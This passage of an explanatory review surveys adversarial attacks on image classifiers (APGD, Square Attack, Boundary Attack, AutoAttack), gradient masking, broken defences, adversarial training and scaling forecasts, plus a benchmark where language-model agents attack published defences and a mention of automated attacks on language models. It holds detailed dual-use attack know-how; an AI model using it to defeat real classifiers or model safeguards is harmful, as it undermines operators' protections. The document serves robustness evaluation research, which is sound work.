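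APGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole perturbation set S in one step, and APGD can halve it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The early steps therefore explore S widely, and the later ones refine the best candidate.

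Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy is nearly flat where a model is very confident, and multiplying all the scores by 100 can cause this without changing any answer. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference between scores:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

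Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. With cross-entropy as the loss, a well-tuned PGD left an average empirical robust accuracy of 54.84% across 43 models, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%. On one CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a targeted version of the DLR loss brought it down to 41.16%.

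### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only query a model cannot compute its gradients, but may still see the score or probability of each class. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and measuring how the scores change. This takes more than 3,000 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 150,000 for an ImageNet image. Changing the input along random directions instead takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

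*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate the gradient. Its ℓ∞ attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour value by +ε or −ε. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour within it by +ε or −ε, also at random. The attack keeps the change if it lowers the margin, discards it otherwise, and then tries another square. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

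Square Attack's design is based on the observations that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually push nearly every value to its limit and that image networks are especially sensitive to changes in square blocks. On ImageNet, it needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. Misleading gradients do not affect it, but it needs scores that respond to changes in the input.

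Some systems reveal only the final label, and small changes to a correctly classified image usually don't change it. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it closer to the original. In each round, the attack tries a small random sidestep that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. Near a flat decision boundary, about half of the sidesteps should remain misclassified, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do.

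On an ImageNet network, the resulting images had a median squared distance from the originals less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings, although another gradient-based attack did slightly better. The main drawback is that the attack needs many queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original. If only one causes an error, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly.

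An attacker can also avoid most queries by training a substitute model, using its gradients to make adversarial examples, and submitting those to the real target. Biggio and colleagues' attack on the PDF detector used such a substitute. According to Brendel and colleagues, examples made on several substitutes at once succeeded up to 100% of the time in some settings.

Transferred examples are usually weaker than direct attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared the two on a pair of digit networks, one trained normally and one trained to resist FGSM. On the normal network, direct FGSM caused 89.4% errors, while examples made for the resistant network caused 40.9%. On the resistant network, however, transferred examples caused more errors than direct FGSM, 19.6% against 17.9%. The single direct step must therefore have missed some adversarial examples on that network.

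Adversarial examples can transfer between models, which helps attackers. Researchers also ask whether a defence transfers, meaning whether a model that resists one attack also resists others. A good result on one kind of transfer does not settle the other. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against examples made for other models but only 46% against PGD on the network itself.

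### AutoAttack and what has followed it

Each attack has weaknesses, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every model. It contains two versions of APGD, Square Attack, and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation. At each step, it uses the gradient to approximate the decision boundary as a flat surface and moves towards a point on that surface that is also close to the original image. Whenever it crosses the real boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there.

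| Part | Search | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | One run towards any wrong label | Widely used loss; strongest of the four against models with random components |
| APGD with targeted DLR | One run for each of nine wrong classes | Rescaling the scores does not weaken it |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation for each of nine wrong classes | Different objective, no step size to tune, unaffected by rescaling |
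| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries | Works without gradients |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB broke no images. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together the attacks reduced it to 18.50%, lower than any of them alone, because they succeeded on partly different images.

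Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and for 48 of them AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the defence's own paper reported. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool of RobustBench, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes one candidate, a two-stage attack on the margin between probabilities, and *SDM* (2026) presents another white-box attack for evaluation.

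Claims that a new attack is stronger are hard to compare. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that each new attack beats earlier ones in a different set-up, often with a different number of calls to the model. Its benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of calls and measures how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same framework to judge which attacks researchers can rely on. Smaller perturbations than the best known ones may exist, so the benchmark does not measure how close an attack comes to the true minimum.

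Some researchers have shortened AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which posed no threat to the models it tested, and lowers the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper uses the same shortened test for all its models, so their accuracies can be compared with each other but not directly with those on the leaderboard.

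## Checking whether a failed attack means anything

A failed attack shows only that one search failed. The attack may have taken too few steps, maximised an unsuitable loss, followed a misleading gradient or contained a bug. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defence's designer has to show that no attack succeeds, because an attacker needs only one that does. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

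### How gradients come to mislead an attack

Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples exist, has several causes. The simplest is a saturated output. The four-pixel classifier gives a cat image with pixel values 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 a margin of exactly 1, so the probability of "cat" is 73% and the cross-entropy is 0.31. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no predictions, because the higher score stays higher, but it raises the margin to 100. The probability of "cat" then differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has no number that close to 1, so it rounds the probability to 1. The cross-entropy becomes 0, and so does its gradient, which is proportional to 1 minus the probability. With a gradient of 0, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and PGD usually stays where it starts.

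The new classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the old one. With a budget of 0.15 per pixel, the worst perturbation lowers the old margin from 1 to −0.5 and the new margin from 100 to −50. An attack on the margin loss finds this perturbation in one step, because the gradient of that loss (−300, +200, −100 and +400) has the same signs as before the multiplication. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the cross-entropy also works.

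Another cause is a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues handle this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. If this gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps brightening it until it passes 0.65 and the rounded value jumps to 0.7. The same approximation works for any filter whose output is close to its input, and other steps need a different smooth approximation. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker also has to use the real step when computing the output. When the approximation was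 used there too, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another was many times less effective.

Random components cause a different problem, because the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the loss at a rate of 3 in half of the draws and lower it at a rate of 1 in the other half. Brightening then raises the loss on average, but the gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several draws at each step.

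Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long computation. If each round of a loop halves the gradient, 100 rounds shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. An attacker can use BPDA here too, or avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that relied on saturated outputs. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first one and divides all scores by a large constant during training. At test time the division stops, so the scores are much larger than an ordinary network's. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that this lowered an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the gain to gradients shrinking by a factor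 of 10³⁰. With hindsight, this explanation was a reason for doubt, because a small gradient at the original image does not mean the decision boundary is far away.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by scaling the scores back down and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, they introduced three attacks, including the ℓ2 attack described earlier, that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation, so the defence gave essentially no protection even though it had withstood two published attacks.

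### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues then examined a whole batch of defences. They took nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model that each paper had set itself. Four of the cases show how large the errors were:

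| Defence | What it does to an input image | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | For example, rebuilds the image from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and position of the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
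| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the random resizing defence dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. The defence has about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but averaging the gradient over a sample of them was enough to find perturbations that work for nearly all of them. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random draws, and accuracy still fell to zero.

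Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The defence that was only partially broken, Defense-GAN, replaces a digit with a similar one from an image generator. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

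Another version of thermometer encoding added adversarial training, which trains the model on the perturbations that an attack finds. Its reported accuracy of 80% was the highest of the CIFAR-10 results. However, examples transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67% in the original paper. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without access to the weights had done better than one with full access. The attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used no encoding. This is probably because the model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

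The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues. The other had a much lower claimed accuracy, about 15% at half the usual perturbation limit. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either defence below what was claimed.

Researchers quickly learned to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than the undefended model. The researchers contacted the designers of all thirteen, and everyone who replied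 agreed that the attacks worked.

This time the attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others had maximised a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed. Cross-entropy has this flaw in the earlier ten-class example, where it is highest at a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct.

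Tramèr and colleagues generally made the attacks simpler. If a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered and targeted only those. To get past detectors of adversarial examples, they often picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that made the network's internal activity resemble its activity on that image. The perturbed image is then hard to detect, because the network responds to it much as it would to a normal one. They also found that several defences reduced robustness when added to adversarial training, as thermometer encoding had.

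Independent tests of this kind are rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-evaluates earlier defences. Many published robustness figures therefore probably remain unrevised only because nobody has tried to lower them.

### Purification by diffusion models

DiffPure, introduced in 2022, is a defence of this kind that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure adds random noise to the input and has the diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation disappears with the noise. An ordinary classifier then classifies the cleaned image. The defence is both random and computationally long, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that computing its full gradient often takes an impractical amount of memory.

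*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a competing purifier, traces how successive evaluations of DiffPure fell short:

- The original test used the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the gradient. Later work found this to be a flawed attack.
- A 2023 attack used a better approximation, but still not the full gradient.
- Another attack from 2023 computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. This is slow, and the attack took too few steps or averaged over too few random draws.

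*DiffAttack* (2023) changed the loss as well. Its loss rewards perturbations that disturb the image at intermediate stages of the cleaning, and it outperformed earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. All these evaluations took the defence's design into account, yet some attacks were much stronger than others, so knowing that an attack is adaptive tells us little about its strength. Slowing an attack down is also a poor defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

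In their position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues still name non-rigorous evaluation as a frequent obstacle to progress on small perturbations. Brau and colleagues add that attacks have broken some defences merely by being better tuned.

### An evaluator's checks

A failed attack is more informative if the evaluator has ruled out the common reasons for failure other than robustness. The following checks come mainly from Athalye and colleagues and from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues.

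1. Give the attack more steps and a larger budget. The loss should rise during a run, and doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, though one defence took a million. Success should never fall as the budget grows, and if it does, the search is faulty. PGD should also beat FGSM, and if it doesn't, it is probably stuck at a local maximum.
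2. Remove the budget. Accuracy should drop to zero, since the attacker can now replace the image with one of another class. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If some images survive an unlimited attack, the attack is not working properly, however robust the model may be.
3. Run attacks that use no gradients, including random noise and examples transferred from a similar model. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so the gradient attack should do at least as well on almost every image. If the other attacks find errors that it misses, the gradients are probably masked. Random noise is a particularly simple test. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD needs fixing.
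4. Restart from other random points. Ten starts are often enough to see whether the result depends on the starting point. If each new batch of starts breaks many more images, the loss has many poor local maxima, and the current figure is probably still too high.
5. Attack the whole defence. The attack should take account of every filter, detector and random component, because one that targets only the classifier may produce perturbations that the filter removes. The evaluator should then switch parts off. If an attack on a randomised defence still fails when the random choice is fixed, the randomness is not what stopped it, and the attack probably has a bug.

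A larger discrepancy between attacks is stronger evidence of masking. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack beat the better of two gradient attacks by about twelve percentage points, which strongly suggests masking. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, it beat the original gradient attack by only about one point, and most of the network's robustness within its budget was real.

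Passing all the checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass, and they note that some of the strongest defences fail a few. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of gradient masking might not reveal every case, but other researchers came to treat five of them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), especially for defences that inject random noise. The third check is weak for such defences because the noise also confuses most gradient-free attacks. A model can therefore mask its gradients and still show no gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

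### What RobustBench standardised

Even with a good list of checks, results are hard to compare if each research group chooses its own attacks and settings. RobustBench fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attack (AutoAttack with its standard settings), so designers can't improve a defence's reported robustness by running PGD for fewer steps.

By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, so it can include results from other attacks that find more errors. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticises it for leaving out undefended models, which would show how much clean accuracy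 each defence gives up.

A fixed set of attacks works best on models that resemble those it was designed for. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, relies on scores that respond consistently to changes in the input. A defence with both masked gradients and random outputs can therefore weaken all four. DiffPure's designers used AutoAttack, but with approximate gradients that later work found to be flawed. AutoAttack also searches only for inputs that the model mislabels, not for ones that also evade a separate detector. The robust accuracy it measures is usually a good estimate for an ordinary network with adversarial training, but is weak evidence for a defence that filters, randomises or rejects its inputs until someone has also tried an adaptive attack.

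Designers also know in advance which attacks the leaderboard uses. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack it was trained on, because the model may have learned to mask its gradients from that specific attack. The same could happen when designers use AutoAttack scores to choose among many versions of a defence.

### AI agents that attack published defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AutoAdvExBench tests how well AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, can break defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and another 24 from a self-study course that were rewritten to be easy to understand. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a standard ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds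 if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images falls below half of its accuracy on the clean ones.

In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 broke slightly more of the exercises than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79% against 75%), but more than twice as many of the research implementations (30% against 13%).

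The preprint's best agent on the research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. When gradients existed but pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found a fix. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to robustness. For instance, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

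These results don't show how many of the 51 defences are robust. An agent may fail because the code is old, and Carlini and colleagues caution that even a success is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it. The 2025 figures are also weak evidence on whether Tramèr and colleagues were right about automation. In tests on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still routinely outperform automated attacks. *Claudini* (2026), however, describes agents that designed attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing ones, and it proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any defence.

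## Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training approximately solves the defender's min-max problem by attacking the model throughout training and correcting its answers on the attacked inputs. One round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image, against the model's current weights.
3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
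4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then take the next batch.

Each round needs a new attack because the weights have changed since the previous round. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from only one random start per image in each pass through the data, since the image gets a new start in every later pass.

For example, the four-pixel classifier has a margin of −0.5 on the attacked cat image at a budget of 0.1. One update on that image with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights from 3, −2, 1 and −4 to about 3.04, −1.98, 1.03 and −3.97, and the constant from −0.5 to −0.44. The worst-case margin rises to −0.37. After five such rounds it is positive, so no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for this image.

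### Danskin's theorem and the limits of its use

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation moves as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct. The set S must be compact (for an ℓp ball, this means that it is bounded and includes its edge). The loss must have a gradient with respect to the weights for every δ in S, and this gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and δ. If a single perturbation δ* then maximises the loss,

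gradient of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] = gradient of L(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

where both gradients are with respect to the weights θ. The right-hand side is an ordinary training gradient on the attacked input, so nobody has to differentiate through the attack.

Suppose a model has one weight θ, and its loss under a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 is θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. If θ rises to 0.6, the worst perturbation becomes 0.6 and the loss becomes 0.18. With δ held at 0.5, the loss would be 0.175. This difference of 0.005 shrinks with the square of the change in θ, so the slope of the loss at θ = 0.5 is the same whether δ is held fixed or updated to the worst perturbation for each θ.

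Deep networks violate these conditions in several ways. Many contain ReLUs, units that output zero up to a threshold, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that such points are so rare that training practically never encounters one.

Ties between perturbations are another problem. If the loss is θδ with the same limits on δ, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation ties, and an attack might return δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the update lowers θ and raises the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues claim in an appendix that a nonzero gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent, but they prove only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. It may not fall in the opposite direction if there is more than one maximiser. Exact ties may be rare, but with 100,000 restarts per image they found many separate maxima with similar losses, and a step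 that lowers the loss at one of them could raise it at another.

PGD also finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. The update then reduces the worst loss in that region, but this may not be the worst loss in S.

Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD can miss the highest loss in S. Training can reduce this bound by making the model robust or by making the attack fail, and the training loss alone does not distinguish the two.

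### The networks of 2017

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps per image. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of those perturbed by FGSM. With adversarial training, it correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of those perturbed by PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

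The trained weights may explain why MNIST was comparatively easy. Only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each compared single pixels with a threshold. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so with a budget of 0.3 a black pixel stays at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7. A threshold at 0.5 would remove every such change. The researchers also tried building these features in by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

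Results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, whose photographs contain the full range of shades, than on MNIST. With perturbations limited to 8/255 and seven PGD steps during training, a wide residual network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A version with layers a tenth as wide did worse on both, at 79.4% and 43.7%. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label after PGD training, although they could learn the task from clean images.

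### The collapse of one-step training

Training with FGSM instead of PGD would take much less computation, since each image needs only one attack step. Mądry and colleagues tried this on the same wide network. Its accuracy was 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The FGSM score is suspicious because an effective attack should not make images easier to classify. The researchers attribute these results to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise.

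FGSM's one long step can also land where the model is correct and miss an error elsewhere in S, as in the earlier example with a single input value. The update then has little to correct, so the worst-case loss can stay high while training appears to succeed.

Training with FGSM can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy on clean images stays high while accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to almost zero. A researcher who plots only the training loss, or tests only with FGSM, will miss it. The risk grows with the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at 2/255 kept 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Those trained at 12/255 had 80.23% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack, and adding a random start to FGSM did not prevent the collapse. The paper's own one-step method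 kept 32.13% accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255.

One-step training can work when it avoids the collapse. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93% for two networks from 2020 that used fast adversarial training at 8/255, almost the same as the 44.04% it now lists for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

### Robust overfitting

A model trained against a strong attack can still become robust on its training images but not on new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained on 10-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. After the schedule reduced the size of the weight updates at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), robust test accuracy rose sharply, then fell significantly as training continued.

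Robust overfitting appears as a widening gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images under the same strong attack. Catastrophic overfitting appears as a gap between accuracy under a weak attack and accuracy under a strong one, even on the training images. A stronger training attack helps against catastrophic overfitting, while stopping training near peak robust accuracy or adding more data helps against robust overfitting. Researchers need a separate set of images to find the peak, because choosing the stopping point on the test set would inflate the reported accuracy.

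### TRADES

Plain adversarial training fits the model only to attacked images. TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, gives clean images a term of their own:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

D measures how far apart the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises answers that change under attack and does not use the label. A larger β puts more weight on stability and usually lowers clean accuracy.

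For the four-pixel image, the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 62% to 38%. The clean loss is 0.47, and the distance D, measured as usual by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.12. With β = 5, the second term contributes 0.61, more than the first.

RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08% robust accuracy, nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network with the same architecture, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower. The new loss may not explain the whole gain. The 2020 paper that drew attention to robust overfitting reached 53.42% by stopping ordinary PGD training early, though on a larger network. TRADES also relies on an approximate attack, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, reports that later work found gradient masking in TRADES under some settings.

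### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Most of the later progress came from more training images and larger networks. The table gives milestones from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

| Year | Main change | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
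| 2019 | TRADES loss | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned training | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Images from generative models | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion models | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Model and data sizes chosen with a scaling law | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

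The 2020 work measured the effect of extra data fairly directly. Without the extra images, the same architecture reached a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost nine points lower than with them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that sees them hundreds of times can memorise them. A generative model trained on those images can supply millions of new ones.

The current best entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A later entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to this network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* calls it the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because BPDA, an attack that replaces the gradient of the added operation, lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

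### A forecast of the plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computing could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is 0 for a perfect match. For perfect images, their fitted formula is

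L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images the model sees, and L the TRADES loss on attacked test images. A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. (D and β have different meanings here from those in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however much computing is available. For imperfect images, B and E also depend on the FID. The fitted floor was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the best generators they used.

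The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between network size and number of images. Both should grow roughly with the square root of the computation, so with a hundred times more computation, each should be about ten times larger. The previous record holder was too large for its dataset by this standard. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third its size and improved AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A longer run produced their record of 73.71%.

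The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation.

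The formula's successful prediction at the old record holder's budget supports it over a short range, but is weak evidence of its accuracy so far beyond the data. Nearly all the evidence comes from one family of networks and one training recipe. A second formula, which handled poor images better, gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. It seems safe to conclude that simply scaling up this recipe is a very inefficient way to gain robustness, but the height of the plateau is much less certain.

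### Attacked images that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, compared with well over 80% on the same images before the attack. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

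The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, so the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

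The study had only three participants, all members of the research team, and the 90.46% figure depends on the untested assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other images. The attack also targeted the network. Searching for perturbations that confuse people might lower human accuracy further, so the close match with the forecast may be a coincidence.

The broader finding is more secure, because the usual scoring is wrong if perturbations change what even some images show. Research on larger photographs had already found that attacks on robust networks can mislead people. In an informal test reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a lecture audience choosing from a limited set of classes agreed with the attacker's chosen label for images changed by at most 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial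 Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether people notice the perturbation, and observers succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8/255. These results undermine the idea that this budget is always too small to matter to a person, although a visible change need not alter an image's class.

### The forecast since 2024

The record has not changed since 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues are still first on the April 2026 list, and *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no leaderboard entries newer than 2024. The lack of newer entries is consistent with slow progress, but it doesn't test the plateau, because fewer groups may be submitting models. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained models at a scale that could test it.

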